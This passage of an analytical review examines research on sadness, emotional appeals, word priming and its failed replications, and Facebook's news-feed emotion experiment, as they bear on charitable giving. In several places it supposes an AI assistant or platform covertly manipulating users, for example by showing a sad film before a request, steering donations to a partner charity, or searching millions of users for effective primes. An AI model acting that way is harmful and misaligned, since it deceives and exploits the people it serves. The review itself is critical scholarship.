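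The donors would have little reason to suspect anything either, since they intended to give €5 to a good cause and did. It may also be easier to sway a choice between two similar charities than to persuade someone to give, because a donor who switches loses nothing. A company whose assistant offers a choice of causes could therefore steer donations to a partner without getting anyone to give more, at the expense of charities its users might otherwise have chosen.

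The experiment had no sad or angry group because the platform did not want visitors to associate it with a bad experience. Other charities presumably have the same worry, which limits how they can use unpleasant feelings. It would limit an AI assistant less if the assistant showed someone a sad film and brought up a charity afterwards, and the person never connected the two.

### What the studies of sadness add up to

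Theories of mood conflict most about sadness, and the largest synthesis suggests that sad people are slightly more helpful. Fan and Cheng (2025), in *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior*, pooled 70 effect sizes from 41 studies with 10,173 participants. The average correlation between sadness and prosocial behaviour (actions that benefit other people, such as helping, sharing or donating) was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.18.

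With a £1 bonus and a standard deviation of 40 pence, an effect of this size (d = 0.26) would add about ten pence per person. That would be useful to a charity that asks millions of people, but too small to detect in any one donor.

Fan and Cheng's average combines results for incidental sadness, integral sadness and temperament, so it does not estimate how a sad film affects an unrelated donation. It includes studies of infants under two, toddlers whose mothers were depressed, and adults responding to other people's fake displays of sadness. Some studies measured a lasting tendency to be sad, and others counted lies told for someone else's benefit as prosocial behaviour.

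Fan and Cheng list every effect they used. For young adults and donations, seven of the correlations with sadness concern actual behaviour and five concern stated willingness to give. Weighted by sample size, they average about 0.11 for behaviour and 0.28 for willingness, so sadness apparently affects what people say they would give more than what they give. The results of these studies differ widely. Ibanez and Roussel induced emotions in the laboratory, and the correlation listed for their study, based on 84 people, is −0.22, meaning that sadder people gave less.

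The list also contains errors. It records the male share of one sample as 3.35, although a share cannot exceed 1. For the donation experiment in *The Face of Need* (Small and Verrochi, 2009), it gives 100 participants and a correlation of 0.005, but the paper reports 151 participants and a test result that implies a correlation of about 0.25. Fan and Cheng may have compared different groups, but two such entries among 70 are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

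Fan and Cheng conclude from a *p-curve* analysis that the effect is real and that publication bias does not explain it. A p-curve is the distribution of the statistically significant p-values in a set of studies. If there were no true effect, p-values just under 0.05 would be as common as those near 0.01, whereas a true effect makes the smaller ones more common. The analysis is evidence that sadness is related to helping in at least some of the studies, but missing null results could still have inflated the average effect.

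Most of the studies were too small to detect the average effect, a correlation of 0.13. Detecting it with 80% power requires about 460 people, and only two of the 70 effects come from samples that large. The most extreme correlations, 0.64 and −0.46, come from samples of 52 and 60.

Only age clearly changed the result; sex and the method of inducing sadness made no significant difference. An effect of age would fit the theory that sad people help others in order to feel better, a habit that children have to learn. But some of the classic evidence for this theory is limited. Fan and Cheng list correlations from Cialdini and Kenrick's experiment on mood and generosity of 0.08 and 0.14 for children of primary-school age and 0.62 for adolescents, of whom there were only 14.

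Studies of incidental emotions have conflicting results, which *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives as the reason for a separate meta-analysis. Köbrich Leon and Schobin review several of the experiments. Drouvelis and Grosskopf found that angry people contributed less than happy people, but this difference alone does not show whether anger reduced contributions or happiness increased them. Ibanez and colleagues found that incidental emotions did not make people more likely to donate to charities, but among those who donated, people feeling awe gave more. Gifts in the pledge drive were also larger, with no clear change in the number of givers.

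*Viral social media videos can raise pro-social behaviours when an epidemic arises* compares two positive videos, one about volunteers and one about leadership. The volunteer video produced stronger positive emotions and had larger effects on prosocial behaviour in an economic experiment. This is consistent with positive feeling making people generous, but viewers may also have followed the volunteers' example regardless of their mood.

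Music is a cleaner way to change a mood because it doesn't need a story. Wu, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Tunes that move us*, had 42 students read 21 short stories about people in difficulty, such as a woman boarding the last bus home with a dead phone and no change for the fare. Each story came with 30 seconds of happy piano music, sad piano music or white noise. The students later reread the stories in silence and rated how willing they would be to help. They were most willing when the story had come with sad music.

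Students' average mood fell even with happy music, though. On a scale from 1 (very sad) to 7 (very happy), they averaged 4.45 at the start, 4.11 after stories with happy music and 3.12 after stories with sad music. Reading a series of stories about people in trouble had presumably lowered their spirits. The experiment therefore compared sadder readers with less sad ones, and provides little evidence about whether cheerfulness reduces helping.

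The sadness was also not entirely incidental, because the music played while students were imagining the person in trouble and may have made that person's situation seem sadder. Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to empathy. Sad music might therefore work during a charity appeal but not five minutes before it, though no real money was at stake in the experiment.

### Sadness caused by the appeal

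Small and Verrochi first showed that integral sadness could raise real donations, then compared it directly with incidental sadness. In the first experiment, 151 students and university staff received $10 in cash and a flier for a children's cancer charity at the end of a laboratory session. The flier showed a photograph of a boy or a girl with a happy, neutral or sad expression. The children were healthy kindergarten pupils, so only their expressions suggested distress. Participants could put any part of the $10 in an envelope, which they sealed and handed in even if it was empty.

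When the child in the photograph looked sad, 77% of people gave something, compared with 52% when the child looked happy or neutral. The average gift was $2.49 with the sad photograph and just under $1.40 with either of the others. The increase came mainly from more people giving, since those who gave did not give significantly larger amounts when the child looked sad. A difference of 25 percentage points from one photograph is large, and with about 50 people per group the true effect could be much smaller.

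In the following experiments, Small and Verrochi measured sympathy instead of money, because questions about feelings might have made participants suspicious of a real appeal. They asked people to rate how upset, worried or compassionate they felt about the child on a scale from 1 to 7, and averaged the answers. The sad face raised sympathy to 4.2, from 3.4 with the neutral face. It also made viewers sadder, and their sadness statistically accounted for most of the rise in sympathy. Small and Verrochi call this *emotional contagion*, in which people automatically catch the feeling they see on another person's face.

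Participants could see the photograph but seem to have underestimated its influence. When asked what had caused their sympathy, they gave more weight to their own sympathetic nature and to the child's age and health than to the child's expression. Those who saw a sad face became more sympathetic as a result, but they rated the expression as no more important than those who saw a happy face did.

The last of the five experiments separated the two kinds of emotion. Some of the 146 participants saw pictures of happy or sad children. Others wrote about what made them happiest or saddest in their own lives.

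| Source of the feeling | Sympathy when happy | Sympathy when sad | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's faces (integral) | 2.34 | 3.17 | 0.64 |
| Participant's own life (incidental) | 3.24 | 3.13 | −0.08 |

Sadness increased sympathy only when it came from the children's faces. On this evidence, an assistant raising money for a children's hospital would do better to show a sad child than a sad film about a dog.

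This is less decisive than it looks because the test for a difference between the two kinds of sadness only just reached significance, and people who had written about their own lives were about as sympathetic in either mood as those who had seen sad faces. Both moods may have increased sympathy, which would be consistent with earlier research on helping. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't rule this out. It shows that incidental sadness had no advantage over incidental happiness, but not whether incidental sadness had any effect.

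Small and Verrochi tested whether sad appeals also drive people away by letting 187 participants choose repeatedly between advertisements for a children's charity and a wilderness charity. People who had seen sad children were as willing to look at more of the children's advertisements as people who had seen happy or neutral children, but nobody was asking them for money. Köbrich Leon and Schobin cite a field experiment by Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman in which a spoken request for a donation increased both generosity and the number of people who avoided the person asking. A platform that controls when and where a request appears could make it much harder to avoid.

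### Feeling or calculating

How people are thinking when they receive a request may matter as much as their mood. Small and Verrochi expected careful thought to weaken the effect of the sad face, and tested this on 483 people. Half saw only a photograph of the boy, and the other half also read about his diagnosis of advanced cancer. To limit how much some participants could think about the appeal, the experimenters had them remember a seven-digit number, while the others had to remember only two digits.

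| Memory task and appeal | Sympathy, happy face | Sympathy, sad face |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits, photograph only | 2.52 | 3.34 |
| Two digits, photograph and diagnosis | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Seven digits, photograph only | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Seven digits, photograph and diagnosis | 3.48 | 3.80 |

Among people with attention to spare, reading the diagnosis removed the advantage of the sad face. Small and Verrochi conclude that deliberation overrides emotional contagion. The averages suggest a slightly different explanation, because sympathy for the sad child hardly changed while sympathy for the smiling child rose by more than a point. Readers seem to have responded to learning that a cheerful-looking boy was gravely ill, rather than reasoning themselves out of their sympathy.

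The claim that distracted people remained sensitive to the face is less well supported. It rests on two differences of about 0.3 points, and with roughly 60 people per group, neither is convincing by itself. The experiment only hints that busy or tired people might be easier to sway with a picture. The question matters because a system that tracks its users could tell when they are busy or tired.

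An unemotional task before the request might also act as a prime by changing how people think about the request. In an experiment that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007, some participants solved simple arithmetic problems and others answered questions about their feelings. They then read about either one named child or the millions of people in need, and could give part of their payment to a charity. Among those who read about the child, the arithmetic group gave about half as much as the feelings group. Among those who read the statistics, the arithmetic group gave no more than the feelings group.

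The study compared people who did arithmetic with people who answered questions about feelings, so the questions about feelings might have raised gifts rather than the arithmetic lowering them. The result also depends on the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to a larger group described by numbers. If naming a child doesn't increase gifts, arithmetic can't reduce that increase.

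That effect now looks much weaker than it did in 2007. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of about 0.05 (d = 0.10). In 2023 Maier, Wong and Feldman published a preregistered replication of two other experiments from the 2007 paper, with about 1,000 participants, and found no advantage for the identified child. They did not repeat the arithmetic task, so their result does not show that it fails to replicate. Their participants also made hypothetical donations, while those in 2007 gave real money.

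The replication makes an effect as large as the original unlikely, but it can't distinguish a very small effect from none. Its sample was only about a third of the size needed to detect a d of 0.10, and the original calculation experiment was also far smaller than needed. The original finding that gifts fell by half needs a large replication with real money before anyone treats arithmetic as a way to make people less generous or as a defence against emotional appeals.

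## Word, money and religion primes, and the dispute over their replication

Many primes, such as doing arithmetic before reading a charity appeal, are supposed to work without any emotion. The most famous are single words. Psychologists have reported that reading a few of them can make people walk more slowly, keep more of their money or give more of it away, without knowing why. If that were true, an AI system that writes much of what a person reads could influence their behavior through its choice of words, with little need for emotional material such as sad films.

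### Three famous experiments

In 1996, Bargh, Chen and Burrows published a set of experiments that used a fake language test. In the first, 34 students at New York University made 30 short sentences out of jumbled words. For some students, half of the items contained a word related to rudeness, such as "bother" or "bluntly". A second group had polite words, such as "respect" and "patiently", and a third had neutral words. Each student then went to find the experimenter, who was talking to someone else and ignored them.

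Students who had read the rude words waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 seconds after neutral words and 558 after polite ones. But 21 of the 34 did not interrupt within the ten-minute limit, so the differences depend on the 13 who did.

The next experiment made the article famous. Thirty students took the same kind of test, which for half of them included words associated with old age, such as "Florida". As they left, thinking the session was over, someone with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk along 9.75 metres of corridor. According to PSU Psychology's *Priming effect*, a teaching page on the study, they took 8.28 seconds after the old-age words and 7.30 seconds after neutral ones, so the primed group walked about 12% more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* gives the effect size as d = 1.04. Bargh and colleagues repeated the experiment with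 another 30 students and found an effect size of 0.79.

Vohs, Mead and Goode applied the method to money in 2006, in nine experiments with a few dozen participants each. In one, students unscrambled phrases that were either about money or neutral. They had received $2 in quarters for taking part and could put some of it in a collection box for a student fund. Those who had read about money gave 77 cents on average, and the others gave $1.34.

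Religious words seemed to have the opposite effect. In 2007, Shariff and Norenzayan had 50 people unscramble sentences. Half of the people got sentences containing words such as "divine", "sacred" and "spirit". Everyone then played an anonymous dictator game, choosing how much of $10 to leave for a stranger. The group that had read religious words left $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 in the control group. Few fundraising techniques more than double giving, as the religious words did here.

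### From a word to an action

Bargh and colleagues built their explanation on an idea from William James, who argued in 1890 that thinking of an action makes a person more likely to perform it. Applied to the corridor, it has four steps:

1. The words make the idea of old people easier to recall.
2. That idea brings to mind traits people associate with old age, including slowness.
3. The mind uses overlapping representations to perceive a behaviour and to carry it out, so thinking of slowness also prepares slow movement.
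4. The person slows down without ever having intended to.

Only the first step is ordinary semantic priming. As evidence for the third step, Bargh and colleagues cited a 1983 experiment by Carver and others. Participants who had seen hostile words too briefly to notice them gave longer electric shocks to an actor posing as a learner. But the experimenter had told participants to give shocks, and Bargh and colleagues wanted to show that a prime could produce behaviour nobody had asked for.

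Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, doubted the second step. Research on the brain suggests that a word's meaning activates little else unless the word is conspicuous and the person is attending to it. A few words about age in a grammar exercise are neither conspicuous nor obviously relevant, and they are linked to walking only through the idea of slowness.

Any effect of money or religion primes on donations would be even less direct, because neither word describes an action. Researchers have proposed that money makes people feel less connected to others, and that religious ideas make them less selfish. Primes might also activate goals, in which case their effect should depend on what the person already wants. Dai and colleagues describe research in which priming people with a brand of iced tea made them drink more of it only if they were thirsty.

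### What happened when other people tried

Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with 120 students in Brussels, twice as many as in the two original experiments combined. They replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing which students had read the old-age words. The primed students, who were expected to walk more slowly, took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor, while the others took 6.39 seconds. The difference was not significant.

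They then tested whether the experimenters could have produced the original result. Ten new experimenters tested 50 students, and this time the experimenters knew which words each student had read. Half of the experimenters had been led to expect primed students to walk slowly, and the other half to expect them to walk fast.

| Experimenter's expectation | Old-age words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
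| Primed students will be slow | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Primed students will be fast | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |

The sensors showed primed students walking more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to, presumably because experimenters behaved differently towards students they expected to be slow. Expectations also biased the stopwatch times. Experimenters who expected fast walkers recorded the primed students as more than half a second faster than the others, although the sensors showed no such difference.

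Doyen and colleagues thought that the words and the experimenter's expectations had worked together, and did not conclude that priming is an illusion. Their result is itself fragile, because there were only five experimenters in each half. Bargh replied that in 1996 neither the experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch knew who had read which words. If so, expectations cannot explain the original finding, but the failure of the larger experiment still needs explaining.

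Bargh also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness, and that an old-age word in all 30 sentences might have been too obvious. The first objection is weak, because Doyen and colleagues chose their words after asking 80 people which adjectives they associated with old age. The second has some merit. Only four of the 60 primed students said that the sentences had to do with old people, but when asked to choose among four pictures of types of people, the primed group picked the elderly person more often than chance. This is a problem for both sides, because participants who report noticing nothing may have noticed something.

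FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, a catalogue entry on the 1996 article, lists one other replication, by Pashler and colleagues in 2011, which also failed. According to Replication Index, earlier failures had attracted little attention because researchers published them as evidence about when priming works. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29 for the same comparison, neither significant, in a paper on another topic. Later results varied between −0.05 in 2008 and 0.70 in 2011.

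The money and religion experiments also failed to replicate. Mac Giolla and colleagues list a 2019 re-examination of the money experiments by Rohrer, Pashler and Harris among several studies that used large samples and very similar procedures but could not reproduce a priming result. For religion, the closest test is Gomes and McCullough's 2015 preregistered replication of the dictator game experiment. They found no effect of religious words on gifts.

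These failures at least partly changed the mind of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one of priming's most influential supporters. He had told readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012, worried about the field's reputation, he emailed Bargh and other leading researchers and urged them to settle the matter with rigorous replications of their own. A pooled sample of 400 would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40. The researchers never carried out the project, and Bargh told a journalist, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

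In 2017, Kahneman wrote in a comment on Replication Index that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He still believed that primes could influence actions, though he gave up the claim that the published experiments left readers no choice but to agree.

### The case for priming

Supporters argue that hundreds of experiments should not be judged by the failure of a few. Dai and colleagues make this case most thoroughly. They found an average d of 0.37 across 862 effects in 351 studies. The effect did not depend on a single kind of prime, with 0.47 for primes about money and 0.38 for primes about religion, morality and helping. It was also about the same whether or not researchers had carefully questioned participants about what they noticed.

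They accept that the literature is biased. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. They tried several methods of correcting for this bias and claim that some effect remains.

| Studies included, or correction applied | d |
|---|---|
| All studies, no correction | 0.37 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.26 |
| Adjusting for small studies (two methods) | 0.15 and 0.29 |
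| Journals strongly prefer significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Significant results 10,000 times likelier to appear | 0.14 |
| Journals strongly prefer significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

Most of these estimates are well above zero, and the dispute is about the lowest ones. Dai and colleagues prefer to assume that journals publish significant results in either direction, because their collection includes negative effects as well as positive ones. But a researcher who predicts that religious words increase giving will probably find it easier to publish a significant increase than a significant decrease. The estimate of 0.03 is based on a severe preference for results in the predicted direction. It also doesn't account for the fact that several effects often come from the same study. A different method that does account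 for this still found a significant effect under a severe preference for the predicted direction. The corrections don't settle the dispute, because nobody knows what kept the missing studies from being published.

The preregistered studies avoid much of this problem, and they found almost no effect. Dai and colleagues reply that there are only 13 such effects, from three reports, and that most of the studies were replications. They argue that people who repeat an experiment also make choices that can affect the outcome, and that journal editors may find a failed replication more interesting than a successful one. These biases are possible, but even with so few effects, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with a true average of 0.37. Dai and colleagues also report that an earlier meta-analysis of money priming found an average effect of 0.31 overall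 and 0.01 in preregistered studies.

Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who writes Replication Index, objects that Dai and colleagues count old experiments without preregistration as evidence for priming while treating preregistered failures as inconclusive. Most of the studies did not check carefully what participants noticed, and he also objects that Dai and colleagues considered awareness unlikely in these studies because the effect is subtle. That assumes part of what the experiments were supposed to show. Few people would dispute that a visible word about money might affect a donation if it reminds someone of their rent.

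Schimmack also objects that an average does little to predict the result of the next experiment. Dai and colleagues found that effects varied widely between studies, but did not report the range in which a new study's effect would be expected to fall. Their estimates of the variation imply a standard deviation of about 0.40 between true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.37, 95% of them lie between about −0.4 and 1.2, and nearly one in five is negative. So even someone who accepts the average should expect some primes to backfire. A charity that put religious words in its appeals could not tell from the average whether it had chosen an effective prime.

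### Who ran the replication

Mac Giolla and colleagues collected every close replication they could find. The 70 replications covered 49 findings and had about 30,000 participants in total, compared with about 3,000 in the original experiments. Only 12 produced a significant effect in the original direction. Someone from the original team had helped conduct each of those 12, which set them apart from the rest.

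| Replication team | Replications | Successful | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

No successes in 52 attempts is about what one should expect if the primes do nothing. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in the predicted direction on average, and none about a quarter of the time. If every effect were really 0.37, a replication of typical size, with about 130 people, would succeed a little more than half the time, so independent teams should have had nearly 30 successes.

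One explanation is that the original researchers have a skill that others lack. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, because more than 160 researchers took part in the independent replications. Another is that researchers who want an effect to be real may analyse their data in ways that favour it, or not report failed attempts. The 12 successful replications had a median of 60 participants, against 132 for the unsuccessful ones, and only one of the 12 was preregistered. This fits the second explanation better, though it doesn't prove that any particular team did anything wrong.

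Priming effects have also mostly failed to replicate when many laboratories run the same experiment. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, count 17 such attempts and one success. In that one, people who read a text calling others "consumers" instead of "individuals" expected them to save less water. As Baumeister and colleagues point out, "consume" is more or less the opposite of "conserve", so the word may have told readers something about the people described.

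These three researchers are not hostile to priming. They set out to explain why multi-site projects so rarely reproduce social psychology's findings, and they think much of the fault lies with the projects. Of the 36 main projects they reviewed, across all topics, only four succeeded. Many discarded 20% to 40% of their participants for reasons such as failing attention checks, and some failed to produce the state of mind they were trying to test. Someone contributing one sample to a large project mainly wants to finish it, and has less reason to make participants care about the task than a researcher with a new theory does. If primes work by activating a goal, they may not affect bored participants, who may lack the relevant goal.

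### How both averages can be correct

Both teams calculated their averages correctly. Dai and colleagues averaged reported effects, most of them from original studies, while Mac Giolla and colleagues averaged the results of replication attempts. The two averages would agree only if the reported effects were a fair sample of all the experiments run and the findings that researchers tried to replicate were a fair sample of priming research.

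In the extreme case where no prime has any effect, a meta-analysis and independent replications can have very different averages. With about 30 people per group, the few experiments that succeed by luck will average a d of about 0.6, as calculated earlier. If 60 of every 100 results in a meta-analysis are lucky successes and the other 40 average zero, the overall average is 0.36. Independent replications of the same experiments will average zero.

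In a collection the size of Dai and colleagues', the example requires about 500 lucky results. With honest analysis, only one experiment in 40 succeeds by chance in the predicted direction, so researchers would have had to run about 20,000 experiments and leave nearly all of them unpublished, which is hard to believe. If they also tried different outcomes, comparisons and exclusions until something worked, and this raised the success rate to one in four, 2,000 experiments would be enough. That is much more plausible for a field this popular. The real explanation could also be a mixture of some true effects and many false ones.

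The 35 findings that independent teams tested may not be a fair sample either, because the teams may have chosen findings they already doubted, as Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge. But those findings include some of the results that made the field famous, and nobody has produced a better set that independent teams can reproduce. The independent teams' average effect of about zero is the better guide to whether a word prime will change behaviour.

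### Do primes need the right conditions?

The main reply to these failed replications is that priming depends on context. A word that calls up one association in an American student in 1996 may call up another in a Belgian student in 2012. The effect may also depend on what the person wants, and Dai and colleagues found some support for this. Primes that named a behaviour or goal, such as "achieve", normally had an effect size of about 0.38, but it reversed to −0.45 when people placed a low value on that goal.

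The evidence for the reversal comes from eight effects at most. It also offers little support for the experiments on money and religion, because Dai and colleagues found no such pattern for primes that don't describe a behaviour. Anyone who believes that money and religion primes work needs some other condition to explain why they fail.

In a 1979 experiment by Srull and Wyer, people who had unscrambled hostile sentences judged an ambiguous character to be more hostile, by about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A project with 26 laboratories later found a difference of less than a tenth of a point. Critics replied that the project had used crowded lecture halls and the same materials everywhere. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, by McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, tested this context argument directly.

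Twenty-nine laboratories tested again, in quieter conditions, whether aggressive phrases lead people to judge a character as more hostile. Each laboratory wrote at least 50 aggressive phrases, such as "hit his face", had local participants rate them, and kept the 24 most aggressive. Each also wrote its own story about a character and checked that local readers found him moderately hostile. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or suspected that the sentences had influenced them, which left 1,641 participants. The effect size (d) was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so it was not significant. A parallel experiment with the standard materials found a d of 0.09, which was also not significant.

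The laboratories' results with their own materials also varied no more than chance would predict. If the effect depended on local conditions, some laboratories should have found clear effects and others none. McCarthy and colleagues also showed that real relationships appeared in their data. People who called reading a hobby reported reading more books, and men were about 8 centimetres taller than women. Those checks don't fully resolve the complaint about engagement, because a bored person can still report their height. The researchers also had to exclude more than a third of the participants, with more exclusions after hostile sentences than after neutral ones.

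The independent replications in Mac Giolla and colleagues' collection show the same lack of variation, even though they tested 35 different findings. Hidden conditions could explain this only if they were absent from all 52 attempts.

Even if the reply is right, priming would be hard to use on purpose. Knowing that a word increases giving under some unknown combination of culture, mood, wording and motive doesn't help a fundraiser, who might just as easily reduce donations by using it. If Baumeister and colleagues are right that primes need engaged participants, someone half-reading a social media feed is a poor target. A long conversation with a chatbot might be more engaging, but that is a guess.

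A machine could still find the conditions by trial and error, without understanding them. In a hypothetical case, a platform can combine words, audiences and moments in 1,000 ways. Ten combinations raise donations with a d of 0.40, and the rest do nothing. The platform tests each combination on 400 users, the sample size suggested for Kahneman's project. It will find nearly all of the ten, along with about 25 useless combinations that did well by luck. When it retests the apparent winners on new users, probably no more than one of the useless ones will do well again. The search takes about 414,000 people, less than half a percent of a platform with 100 million users.

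A large AI system could find conditions that psychologists have missed, if they exist, and the replications can't rule that out. If a prime worked with a d of 0.37 in one setting out of 20, independent teams could easily have failed to replicate it 52 times in a row. If it worked in about one setting in ten, such a run of failures would be unlikely. Defenders of priming can therefore still argue that rare, exploitable conditions exist, but only if they give up the claim that priming is a robust and general influence on behaviour.

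The search also gets harder as the number of conditions grows. Twenty yes-or-no features of a person and their situation make over a million combinations, and testing each on 400 people would take more than 400 million people. A search could skip most of these combinations if similar situations had similar effects. But it would still need data on the features that matter, and those features would have to stay the same long enough for the results to be useful.

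If none of the 1,000 combinations worked, the first round of tests would still produce about 25 apparent successes. A company that stopped there would believe it had found 25 ways to influence its users, a mistake similar to the one readers of the priming literature made. A platform can easily retest, so a careful company would soon discover the error.

A system rewarded for donations would have no reason to limit itself to faint cues. It could also test photographs, arguments, suggested amounts and the timing of the request. In Small and Verrochi's experiment, a sad child's face raised the share of people who gave by 25 percentage points. Even an effect a quarter of that size would probably show up in such tests long before any effect from words hidden in a scrambled sentence.

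## Covert influence in small doses: altered news feeds and an eight-week chatbot experiment

In January 2012, Facebook ran a one-week experiment on 689,003 users without telling them. It changed what they saw in their news feeds, the list of friends' posts that its software selects for each user. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The experiment tested whether people catch emotions from friends' posts, much as Small and Verrochi thought people catch sadness from a photograph.

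Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. The researchers removed some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts that week.

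| Posts withheld | Change in share of positive words | Change in share of negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The d of 0.001 is probably a mistake. The formula used earlier for the pen prices gives the same values as reported for the other three test statistics, but about 0.01 for this one. With about 155,000 people in each group, the experiment was just large enough to detect an effect of 0.01 reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.001 would have required nearly 16 million people per group.

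Even the largest of these changes is tiny. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one positive word in every thousand. Users who posted anything wrote just under 200 words each during the week, so a typical user would write one fewer positive word every five weeks. Withholding positive posts had a more noticeable effect on how much people wrote, reducing it by about 3%. A company that depends on its users' activity therefore has a reason not to make their feeds gloomier.

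Kramer and colleagues argue that even a small effect is meaningful because the change to the feeds was minimal, but how minimal it was is debatable. Nearly 47% of posts counted as positive, so if the chances of omission were spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the average user in the group shown fewer positive posts lost almost a quarter of the feed.

### Words as a measure of feeling

A program that counts words will register "I'm not happy" as positive because it contains "happy". With so many users, such errors are more likely to hide a real effect than to create one. Kramer and colleagues also note that the word counts correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. But people can change their words without changing their mood. They may match the tone or topics of the posts they see. For example, someone whose feed contains no birthday greetings has less reason to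 write "happy birthday".

Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. This is reasonable, but it relies on the two weakest results. For the rise in positive words, the published p-value is below 0.003, but the test statistic implies one of about 0.03. The experiment shows that the feed influenced what people wrote, but the researchers did not ask them how they felt.

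Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, looked for the same spread without altering anyone's feed. Across millions of Facebook users, they found that rain changed the emotional wording of people's posts and of posts by their friends in other cities where it was not raining. If emotional wording spreads like this, an experiment that counts only the people whose feeds changed will miss part of the effect. But this study also measured words rather than feelings, and as the surveys of life satisfaction showed, rain may have very little effect on how people feel.

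### Consent

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that the project did not fall under its rules for research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, defended the decision to publish the article but called the data collection "a matter of concern". As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but Verma thought it might still have fallen short of the principles behind them, which include a chance to opt out. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, added that nobody knows how such large experiments affect the people in them.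 They instead observed ordinary Twitter activity for a week, which avoids manipulating users but leaves more room for other explanations of why people's tweets resemble those they read.

Telling users which posts were missing might have removed the effect, since Schwarz and Clore found that people discount a mood once they know where it came from.

### Multiplying by a hundred million

The main defence of the Facebook result is that, on a large network, "even small effects can have large aggregated consequences". Kramer and colleagues estimated that an effect size of d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

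The table shows how an effect of d = 0.02 would change several outcomes. As in earlier examples, people give from a £1 bonus, and their gifts have a standard deviation of 40 pence. For the two choices, people's inclinations are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | One person | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words written in a week | 0.2 fewer | 20 million fewer |
| Gift from a £1 bonus | 0.8 pence more | £800,000 more |
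| A choice that half of people make | Chance rises from 50% to 50.8% | 800,000 more people |
| A choice that 1% of people make | Chance rises from 1% to about 1.05% | About 55,000 more people |

Both columns describe the same effect. No individual would notice it, and a randomly chosen person from the affected group would outscore one from the control group only 50.6 times in 100. Yet 800,000 changed choices could decide an election or pay for a hospital wing. The arithmetic behind the argument about scale is correct, and someone who cares about totals should accept it, but it doesn't support the idea that a platform can control what a particular person does.

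The table also assumes that the choice itself shifts by 0.02, whereas the Facebook experiment found a shift only in the words people used. Suppose the feed changed feelings by 0.02 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of feeling changed giving by 0.2, as in the earlier example of the sad film. Giving would then change by 0.004 standard deviations, which is a sixth of a penny per person, or £160,000 from 100 million people who each have £1 to give. Scale would also multiply the effect of anything else a platform did. Small and Verrochi's photograph of a sad child had a d of about 0.5, so a charity with access to 100 million people would raise far more by showing them the photograph than by rearranging their feeds for a week.

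The average may also hide large differences between people. A d of 0.02 could mean that every user shifted very slightly, or that 99 users in 100 did not change and the other shifted by two standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues reported only averages. The second possibility would be much more worrying, particularly if the people who shifted were already unhappy.

### The document about insecure teenagers

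In 2017 *The Australian* obtained a 23-page Facebook presentation about the emotions of young users. Ponsford's *Duopoly* says the presentation was for a bank. The newspaper reported that Facebook could monitor posts, pictures and other activity in real time to work out when young people felt, for example, "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Dixit's *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* adds that the users were as young as 14, and that the presentation covered how to reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The presentation also described a weekly pattern in which young people built up their confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcast their achievements at the weekend.

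Facebook rejected the story in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*. It said that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It admitted that the research had skipped its normal review process.

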